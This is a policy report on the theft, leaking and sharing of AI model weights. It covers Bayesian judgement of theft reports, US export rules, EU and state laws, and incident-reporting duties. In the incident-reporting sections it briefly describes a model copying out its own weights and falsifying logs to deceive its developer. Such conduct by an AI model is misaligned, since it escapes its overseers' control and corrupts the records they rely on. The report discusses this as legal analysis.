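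On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illicit access to their weights, and for details of their defences. This information would help to distinguish attempted thefts from successful ones. Khanna warned that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing the weights of one advanced model. Alper, who reported the request for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, noted that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known.

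The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none seems to have published a reply since. A letter from one congressman doesn't oblige them to answer. If they do, a list of failed attempts would confirm that attackers want the weights, but not that any attacker has obtained them. An admission of a successful theft would be much stronger evidence, because it would come from the company whose weights were stolen. A reply of "none known" would be only as reliable as the company's ability to detect a theft.

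### How far one report should change an estimate

Suppose a newspaper reports, citing one unnamed source, that a competitor has stolen a model's weights. Before the report, an analyst thought there was a 5 per cent chance of this. She judges that such a report is 25 times more likely if the theft happened than if it didn't, perhaps because it would appear in 50 per cent of cases with a theft and 2 per cent of cases without one. These numbers are invented.

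Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the theft happened ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)

A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 25 gives odds of 25 to 19, which is a probability of 25 ÷ 44, or about 57 per cent.

The developer then denies the report. The analyst thinks a company would deny a theft in 95 per cent of cases where none had happened and in 60 per cent of cases where one had, either because it didn't know or because it wanted to protect itself. She multiplies the odds of theft by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, which makes them about 15.8 to 19, a probability of 45 per cent. The denial lowers her estimate by only 12 points because most companies that had suffered a theft would deny it too.

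A more specific denial could lower her estimate much more than a bare one. Suppose the company lets outside auditors examine its network records, and they find no sign of a large transfer. She would expect that result in 50 per cent of cases without a theft and 10 per cent of cases with one. Using it instead of the bare denial, she would lower her estimate from 57 to about 21 per cent.

A second newspaper story would raise her estimate from 57 to 97 per cent if it has a separate source and is just as informative as the first. If it only repeats the first paper's claim, her estimate should stay at 57. The result also depends heavily on her prior. If that were 1 per cent instead of 5, the first story would bring her estimate only to about 20 per cent.

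US intelligence agencies would state separately how probable the theft is and how confident they are in that judgement. Their standards for analysis define "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55. Confidence is high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their sources and reasoning. The analyst would call the theft likely before the denial and give it a roughly even chance afterwards. In both cases she should have low confidence, because her estimate depends on one person whom she can't question.

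A 45 per cent chance that the theft happened also doesn't mean that anyone is equally likely to confirm it. Mantic's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* requires "confirmed exfiltration", and courts have their own standards of proof. The analyst could reasonably advise a company to prepare for a stolen copy while giving much lower odds that a question like Mantic's would resolve Yes.

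## Laws and policies that depend on release or sharing

Lawmakers have to attach duties to a definite event, whereas an analyst can work with a 45 per cent chance that someone has stolen a model. American and European lawmakers have chosen different events. Some rules start to apply when weights cross a border or when a single foreigner inspects them, and others when a customer first gets to use the model. US export law does not apply to a model that everyone can download.

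### "Published" in US export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports from the United States that could have both civilian and military uses. The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is "published". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, defines this as material that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include open libraries, unlimited distribution at a public conference and posting on a publicly accessible website.

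OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b easily meets this definition, since anyone can download it and the licence lets them pass it on. AlphaFold 3's weights do not, because Google chooses the recipients and forbids them to share the files outside their organisations. A model that anyone may download but nobody may repost is harder to classify, because it is publicly released but the ban on reposting looks like a restriction on further dissemination. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that copyright protections do not count as such restrictions. That helps a developer who has only kept the copyright, but perhaps not one whose contract with each user forbids copying.

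Some material counts as published before the public sees it. A researcher can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author, a journal editor or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the sender intends to make it public if it is accepted for publication. A university laboratory might rely on this rule to send weights with a paper under review. A company that gives business partners a copy of its weights two weeks before launch would have difficulty relying on it, because no one is deciding whether to accept the weights for publication.

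The definition also has exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the EAR after publication, as do files posted on the internet that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a gun. BIS can therefore write a rule that keeps a file under control after someone posts it. The August 2026 text has no such exception for model weights.

### Whether leaked weights become "published"

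The wording does not specify who must make the material available. Posting on a public website is one of the listed examples, and anyone could download LLaMA when it appeared on 4chan, so on that reading the leak counts as publication of the weights. This reading also has practical support, because requiring a licence to export a file that foreigners can already download achieves little. The objection is that it would let a thief remove a federal control by uploading what he stole.

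During the 2016 revision, a commenter pointed out that the definition did not appear to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and added only that other laws deal with such cases. Its reply could mean that an unauthorised posting falls outside the definition, so the material stays controlled. It could also mean that ownership is irrelevant to the definition and the owner should rely on copyright or trade-secret law.

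Other parts of the 2016 rule slightly favour the second reading. One commenter called internet posting a loophole, because the site might be obscure and the rule set no minimum time online, but BIS confirmed that anything that meets the definition is outside the EAR. The State Department was then proposing a definition for military technical data that excluded material made public without government authorisation. BIS could have used this as a model for excluding unauthorised postings, but it did not add such an exclusion. However, State's proposal concerned the government's permission, not the owner's, and BIS treated comments on that definition as outside the scope of its own rule.

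None of this mentions AI weights, and the law on leaked weights is unsettled. Someone who sends the files abroad before they become public is in a weaker legal position than someone who downloads them later. If exporting the weights required a licence, the sender exported them without one, and a later public upload probably would not cure that violation.

### "Release" to one foreign person

The EAR uses "release" in almost the opposite of its everyday sense. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology or software is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. A single foreign engineer looking at a screen can be enough. A confidential briefing for a visiting scientist can therefore be a "release" that needs a licence, while posting the same material publicly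 takes it outside the rules.

The same section covers "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. Using it to cause a release requires the same authorisation as an export. If encrypted weights are already on a server in Singapore, sending someone there the key can be the regulated act. This is consistent with the test of whether the recipient can run the model.

"Export" is a separate term that covers sending an item out of the United States in any manner, according to Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. It also covers transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Deemed exports exclude transfers of object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people can't easily read.

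The exclusion matters because weights resemble object code: they are long lists of numbers that a person can't make sense of by reading and that do something only when a computer runs them. If the law treated weights as object code, an American could hand a drive of them to a French colleague in Ohio without a deemed export, although mailing the drive to Paris would still be an export. Most of the available opinion is against treating weights this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who regards the weights as the actual technology item.

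Commerce took the term much further in its letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has often used such notices for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. Anthropic said the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Yet the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a limited set of countries.

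Harvard Law Review argues that answering a foreign user's question does not "release" a model. The user never sees the weights, the design or the source code, and BIS's position is that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can distil the model from enough answers, but the EAR excludes object code from deemed exports even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. Harvard's argument seems stronger, particularly because distillation doesn't give anyone the original weights. Under a different theory, some individual answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item, but the letter did not rely on anything so specific.

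Harvard also suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have invoked the "published" exception by arguing that the software was widely disseminated. This argument is weaker because the many people who had used Fable 5 had not received anything they could pass on.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called Commerce's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, though other lawyers thought Commerce had overreached. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, arguing that hosted access is not a "release". On 26 June Commerce dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). By 1 July the government had lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic says US government lifts export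 controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The episode lasted less than three weeks and left the meaning of "release" largely unchanged.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its moving threshold

The Biden administration had already tried to control weights explicitly. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025, created classification 4E091 for the weights of what BIS described as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The E in 4E091 marks the items as technology, which supports treating weights as more than object code.

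According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control left out open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.6 × 10^25, or a little over a third of the threshold. Its weights would have been exempt even if Meta had kept them private.

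The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. A closed model's weights were therefore controlled only if its training had used more than 10^26 operations and it was more powerful than any model the public could download. Controlling weaker models would have achieved little, because a foreign buyer who was refused a licence could download a stronger model instead.

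But this made the scope of an American control depend on what other companies published. If the rule had been in force in July 2026, Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3 might have exempted some American closed models from licensing without any decision by the US government. Officials would also have had to decide what "less powerful" means for models with different strengths. For instance, AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed a longer lag on long attacks than on narrow hacking tasks, so a closed model could be ahead of it on one and behind on the other.

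Whether leaked weights count as published is unsettled, and the answer would have mattered here too. If they do, someone who stole the world's best closed model and posted it could have ended the control on every weaker model. If they don't, exporters would have needed licences for models weaker than one anybody could download.

A companion provision extended the control to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment. In another provision, the drafters warned American cloud companies to look for signs of diversion when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

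In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule remained law, though many writers, including Harvard Law Review, treated it as gone. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, accepted Commerce's position that the rescission was only planned and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce therefore had an unused control made for closed weights when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

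The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and notes that nobody ever enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed 4E091. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule also removed the provision on weights produced abroad. Closed weights can still come under the EAR, but whether they need a licence now depends on the destination, the recipient, the intended use, or another letter like the one to Anthropic.

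### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties most duties of general-purpose model developers to "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Examples in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines include an API, a chatbot on a website, a download from a public repository and a copy installed on a customer's own machines. Public release, restricted sharing and hosted access can therefore all place a model on the market, even though hosted access doesn't transfer the weights.

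Under the AI Act, a model is on the market once it is supplied to a customer or released publicly, whichever happens first, and that date can change the developer's deadline by two years. Developers had to meet the Act's duties from 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. Suppose a company supplied a model to one German customer on 31 July 2025 and posted the weights for everyone on 10 August. The later deadline would apply because the model was on the market in July. The answer to a forecasting question about when the public could download the model would be 10 August.

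Under the guidelines, a developer can even place a model on the market without giving anyone outside the company access to it. This applies if the developer uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a service it provides to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. These developers don't have to write the technical documentation that regulators can request, or the information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

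In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, or imposes restrictions once a product has enough users. It may require users to credit the developer. Mistral's non-production licence doesn't qualify. Kimi K2's licence is harder to classify because it imposes a condition on very large products, but that condition concerns only branding.

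The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. By the estimate above, Llama 3.1 405B is well over that threshold. The Diffusion Rule did the opposite and exempted open weights however powerful the model was, because it controlled exports and a licence cannot restrict a file that is already public. The Act regulates what developers do before and after supplying a model, and they can test and document a dangerous model whether or not they publish its weights.

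A leak probably doesn't place the developer's model on the market, because a thief who uploads the files is not supplying them on the developer's behalf or in the course of its business. But the developer may well have already placed the same model on the market through an API.

### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with ...". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Deploying therefore includes offering a model through a chatbot or API ("use") and sharing or publishing its weights ("copying"), even if only one third party gets access.

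A developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The definition of deployment excludes making the model available to a third party for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it, so AISI can test an unreleased model without triggering the report, even if it receives the weights. People will sometimes disagree about which purpose is primary. Suppose a bank gets a model early, reports its faults to the developer and also uses it to check the bank's own software for security holes. The developer has deployed the model if the bank mainly wanted secure software, but not if the arrangement was mainly a trial, even though the bank has the same access in both cases. The exception depends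 on the purpose of a transfer, which outsiders can seldom observe.

The California legislature defined "deploy" but not "release", although the law uses both terms. A developer's report must give the model's "release date", and large developers must describe how they "secure unreleased model weights". The sensible reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights rather than the product, so the security requirement covers the weights of a hosted model such as Fable 5 but would not cover those of gpt-oss-120b. If "unreleased" described the product, Fable 5 would count as released, and the requirement would exclude its weights and those of most other models worth stealing.

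New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of its model. The amended Act follows California's law in not counting purely internal use as deployment and in making an exception for development and evaluation. Under either law, a theft would not normally count as deployment, because the developer has not made anything available to the thief. Both states deal with thefts through incident reporting.

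### The June executive order and the August framework

In federal policy, the relevant event can come before any public launch. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic, provides for a voluntary period of government review before a developer shares a leading model with trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) identifies the order as Executive Order 14409. California's definition, by contrast, exempts sharing a model for evaluation.

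Such a review is most useful when the partners will receive weights, because the developer can't disable their copies if officials find a problem later.

The order applies to "covered frontier models", and whether a model qualifies depends on a benchmarking process. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says this process was almost certainly incomplete when Commerce acted against Anthropic, and calls the directive somewhat inconsistent with the administration's method for setting thresholds. Anthropic faced a compulsory licence on two models within two weeks of the order, which had offered developers a voluntary review.

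In August the administration followed the order with a more detailed framework, which it had not published by mid-October. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. He says basic facts about the framework remained unknown, including which models it covers, who has seen the text and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. Such an exemption would need to specify whether an American developer that offers hosted access before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, is exempt from the first day or only after publication. It would also need to define "American", since a company in Texas could fine-tune K3 and publish a model whose weights are almost entirely Chinese in origin. The exemption could also give developers a reason to publish models that would otherwise need review, even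 though publication cannot be undone. The text is not yet public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it addresses these problems.

### Chinese open-weight models after Kimi K3

The debate in Washington over Chinese models intensified after Moonshot published K3. Supporters of restrictions can cite the US agencies' accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to train it. If the accusation is true, Americans who download K3 are using capabilities that Moonshot took from Anthropic by fraud, and are helping the model spread.

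China's government rejects the accusations, and other objections to a ban don't depend on that denial being true. A copy of K3 on a machine in Chicago sends data to Moonshot only if the software around it does, and a ban wouldn't retrieve the copies people already have. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different forms of access. Moonshot's API sends prompts to a Chinese company, so the security case for restricting it is much stronger than the one for restricting the weights file. The complaint about distillation applies equally to both.

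The EAR is designed to stop things leaving the United States, but an American who downloads Moonshot's K3 is bringing something in. Harvard Law Review discusses two other powers in connection with the Anthropic order. The first is an emergency order on information and communications technology. It considers this a poor basis for restricting Anthropic because the order was meant for imports from foreign adversaries, but that would make it well suited to restricting Chinese models. The second is the sanctions statute, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services for Russia. That statute bars controls on "informational materials", and a defender of open models could argue that a public file of weights qualifies. Sanctions could more easily stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its API than from running a file they already have.

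The newest measure, the November rule, restricts chips rather than model weights. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of computing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An Nvidia H100 chip rates about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by saying that such companies might rent computing power to train or run advanced models for military and intelligence purposes.

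This is close to the chokepoint approach that Khawam favours, and it reverses earlier policy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's previous advice that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider doesn't ship any goods, software or technology to the user. Harvard made the same argument about hosted models. If BIS can now regulate remote use of a chip through conditions on the chip's export, it may be tempted to look for a similar way to regulate remote use of a model. The new rule doesn't restrict downloading K3, however, and may slow Moonshot's next model more than it limits K3.

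### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Companies have written rules of this kind for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower those safeguards if another leading developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. The capability must be in an area that OpenAI tracks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

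OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements in that area only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause resembles the reasoning behind the Diffusion Rule's exemption. Once anyone can download a model that helps with a dangerous task, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help with the same task. The weakness is that OpenAI makes the judgement itself, about a company competing for its customers. OpenAI must stay more protective than that rival, but this minimum falls whenever the least careful competitor lowers its standards.

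Confirmation would be fairly easy for an open-weight model, because OpenAI could download it, measure its capabilities and test how easily its refusals can be removed. With a hosted model, OpenAI could test the answers but might not know how the rival monitors use. A leak is less clear. Suppose a competitor has good safeguards on its own service, but someone posts its most dangerous model online against its wishes. The competitor hasn't released the model in the ordinary sense, but it did develop it, and the public now has a copy without those safeguards. The baseline risk has risen just as much as if the competitor had published it. The clause's purpose suggests that a leak should count, but its phrase about a developer not instituting safeguards suggests that it shouldn't. A newspaper report of a secret theft would not be enough on either reading, since nobody could rigorously confirm much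 from it.

### One transfer under each text

Suppose that in March 2027 a large Californian developer gives a French manufacturer the complete weights of an unreleased model, under a contract that forbids passing them on. The developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model. The manufacturer will run it on its own servers in Lyon to design products. In this report's terms, this is restricted sharing.

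| Text | Operative term | Does this transfer count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | "Published" | No, one recipient under contract | The weights stay subject to the EAR |
| US export rules | "Export" and "release" | Yes, the files leave the country and foreign staff can inspect them | A licence only if the destination, recipient or use requires one, or Commerce has told the developer so |
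| AI Diffusion Rule, until November 2026 | Closed weights above 10^26 operations | It would have, if the model was ahead of the best open-weight one | A licence on paper, unless an exception for close allies applied; never enforced |
| EU AI Act | "Placing on the market" | Yes, if this is the first commercial supply in the EU | Full duties, including those for systemic risk |
| EU AI Act | Open-source exemption | No, the weights aren't public | No relief |
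| California's SB 53 | "Deploy" | Yes, a third party can use the model | A public report when the developer hands over the weights |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | "Deploy" | Yes, if the model has the required link to New York | Similar disclosure |
| June 2026 executive order | Sharing a "covered frontier model" with trusted partners | Possibly, if the model is covered and the manufacturer is such a partner | Government review first, if the developer volunteers |
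| August 2026 framework | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's framework, if the developer is a rival | "Develop" or "release" | Possibly, if the system is High or Critical and lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards after confirming this |

If the manufacturer were mainly evaluating the model for the developer, the answer under both state laws would change to No. The transfer would still be an export under the EAR, because the EAR's definition doesn't depend on the transfer's purpose. If the developer posted the weights publicly a week later, under a licence that let people share them, the EAR would no longer apply to them, but the AI Act's duties for systemic risk would continue.

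## Legal duties after a leak or a suspected theft

The theft of a model's weights doesn't count as the developer deploying the model or placing it on the market, so it doesn't trigger the duties attached to those terms. The developer may have to report an incident instead. Four texts deal specifically with the loss of weights: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four mention exfiltration, but only the European code clearly requires a developer to report a theft by a person when no one has yet been hurt.

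### Exfiltration under the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

Under the code, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes exfiltration of weights, and ten days to report a death. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. This is broader than the usual meaning because it covers an intruder who opens the files without copying them.

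It is less clear whether the definition covers accidental uploads. An engineer who posts the weights on the wrong page may be authorised to handle them, and strangers who then download them aren't taking them from secure storage. The code mentions "accidental model leakage" when it describes insider threats, but not when it defines exfiltration.

A signatory must report if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to the breach, and the five days run from when it becomes aware of the model's involvement. That wording fits an attack by a model better than the theft of one, since a model doesn't usually cause the theft of its own weights. But the glossary's reference to unauthorised actors would make little sense if human thieves didn't count.

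A developer could still object that a theft is not a "serious incident". The code gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, without mentioning stolen weights. This argument would be harder to make for a company that had signed a commitment to report exfiltration. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

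The first report goes to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and to national authorities where applicable. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. A root cause analysis can come later. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

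### The injury condition in three American states

California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model did certain dangerous things
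- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

The injury condition most naturally applies to access and modification as well as exfiltration, because "access to", "modification of" and "exfiltration of" all share the object "the model weights", and the condition comes after that object. On this reading, none of the three is reportable without an injury, so a developer could know for certain that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the best model in California and not have to report it under this provision.

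The condition sets no minimum severity for the injury, so a broken finger would be enough. But the injury must result from what happened to the weights, and a developer will rarely learn what a thief has done with its model. Even if the developer does find out, it could argue that the thief would have caused the same harm with an open-weight model.

A theft of weights might also meet SB 53's property threshold, because the law counts intangible property and a leading model might be worth more than $1 billion. However, the loss must result from something the model itself does, such as committing theft without human oversight or evading its developer's control. A model that copied out its own weights might fit this description, but a person who copied them to a USB drive would not. The developer could also argue that it had lost no property, since it would still have the original.

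The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four kinds of incident, including the injury condition. Summaries sometimes omit that condition. For example, MS Law Group lists "unauthorized access to model weights" as reportable in Illinois without mentioning that somebody must have been hurt.

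All three laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they would not have covered the 2024 leak of Llama 3.1 405B even if it had injured someone.

### Deadlines, recipients and publicity

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The law doesn't define discovery, so a developer might claim that it discovered an incident only when it finished investigating. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, but the main difference is when the period starts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights New York's "reasonable belief" standard. The 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough facts to support such a belief, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal finding.

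| Text | Reportable loss of weights | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for signatories | A serious breach, including exfiltration | Awareness of the model's involvement; reasonably likely suspicion is enough | 5 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The code doesn't require publication of the report |
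| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or injury | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised totals each year from 2028 |
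| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Anonymised totals each year, the first by 1 January 2029 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. It must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't require a warning before the first death or injury from stolen weights, because a theft becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been hurt.

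Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act sets a start date of 1 January 2028 for published safety frameworks and audits, but its section on incidents has no start date of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties under the 2028 date, which could suggest that the date applies to reporting too.

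The reporting duty in New York and Illinois covers every developer of a frontier model, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that expects to lose a large contract if it discloses a theft might prefer the fine.

### Thirty days after an unexplained copy

Suppose that in March 2028 a large Californian developer offers a hosted model in Europe, New York and Illinois. It has signed the EU code and trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations. On day 0, its logs show that 700 gigabytes have gone from a server storing the weights to an address nobody recognises.

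An engineer may have sent a backup to the wrong place, so the unexplained copy alone probably doesn't make theft reasonably likely. The developer has no clear duty to report on day 0 under any of the four texts.

On day 4 investigators conclude that theft is likely, which meets the European standard, so the first report is due by day 9. A strict regulator might count from day 0, when the developer first knew that its weights had gone somewhere, and set the deadline at day 5. Day 9 fits the wording better, because a developer can't be aware of its model's involvement in an incident before it has reason to think there was one. A cautious developer would still report by day 5.

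In the three states, day 4 changes nothing, because nobody has been hurt.

On day 30 the weights appear online, and their hash matches the developer's own files, so the theft is now also a leak. If the developer sent its first European report on day 9, its next update is due by day 37. The code doesn't clearly require it to report the upload any sooner, so the AI Office could learn of the leak from a newspaper before the developer reports it. If the developer had missed the copying in its logs and learned of the theft only from the upload, its first report would be due by day 35. The developer could hardly claim to have overlooked the upload for long, since signatories commit to checking media reports and social media for incidents.

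The incident can eventually count as resolved even though nobody can recall the copies. Under the code, the developer must take steps to rectify the harm "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the remaining risks.

No state deadline has started by day 30 either. Suppose that on day 90 someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. On day 100 the police show the developer convincing evidence that the attacker used the stolen weights. The developer must then report to New York and Illinois by day 103 and to California by day 115, more than three months after its investigators thought theft was likely.

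Sending the same file to the same address could also become reportable if the model itself had sent it. Suppose investigators find on day 4 that the model copied out its own weights and falsified the logs to hide this from the developer. If that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the deception provision applies even if no one was injured. The developer would then have to report to New York and Illinois by day 7 and to California by day 19.

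### Where to set the threshold

The main argument for a low threshold is that a warning is most useful before a stolen copy spreads. In the example, the upload came 26 days after the finding that theft was likely. In that time, a regulator could have warned other developers about the thief's methods and asked hosting sites to watch for the files. After the upload, it could only have tried to make copies scarcer.

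But a low threshold produces false alarms. Suppose a developer sees 100 unexplained copies a year, and one is a theft. A duty to report every copy would produce 99 false alarms. If a few days of investigation cleared 95 of the innocent copies, the developer could send five reports instead of 100 and still report the theft.

How likely a theft must be before a report is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. If p is the probability of theft, B the benefit of early warning when the theft is real, and C the cost of a report, reporting makes sense when:

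p × B > C, or p > C ÷ B

If the benefit of early warning of a real theft is 20 times the burden of making a report, the developer should report once it thinks theft is more than 5 per cent likely, well before its investigators would call theft "likely". On these invented numbers, a 1 per cent suspicion on day 0 wouldn't justify a report, but the developer shouldn't wait until the suspicion reached 50 per cent. The EU standard could work well if the AI Office weighs the benefit of early warning against the burden of reporting when it interprets "reasonable likelihood". The code gives no percentage, so a developer could reasonably assume that the phrase means more likely than not.

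Reports can also help attackers. A full account of how someone got past a company's defences would help the next intruder, and a government office that collects such accounts from every leading developer is an obvious target. A thief who learned of a report would also know that the developer had noticed the theft. These risks justify keeping first reports short and well protected, but they are a weak reason not to require them. The EU code already lets developers leave the root cause out of the first report.

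The high threshold in the American laws has some advantages. Deaths and injuries are easier to verify than suspicions, and a state emergency office may have little ability to respond to foreign espionage. But the threshold also gives developers a reason not to investigate. After a leak or theft, a company that tries to trace how people use its weights may discover an injury that it has to report, which it probably wouldn't discover otherwise.

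Low thresholds can create a similar problem at an earlier stage. If reasonable suspicion triggers a report, a company might keep fewer logs or discourage investigators from writing down what they suspect. New York's standard helps with unrecorded suspicions because it depends on the facts the developer has learned, not the conclusion it draws. It doesn't help when a company keeps fewer logs and so learns fewer facts, which is why any threshold works better alongside a duty to monitor.

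New York's legislature originally set a much lower threshold. According to National Law Review, the Act as signed in December 2025 covered theft, "inadvertent release", unauthorised access or escape of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer in the example would probably have had to report by day 7, although it could have argued that the theft didn't increase the risk enough. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor had negotiated an amendment, which lawmakers introduced on 6 January 2026. The amendment replaced that definition with California's before the original took effect.

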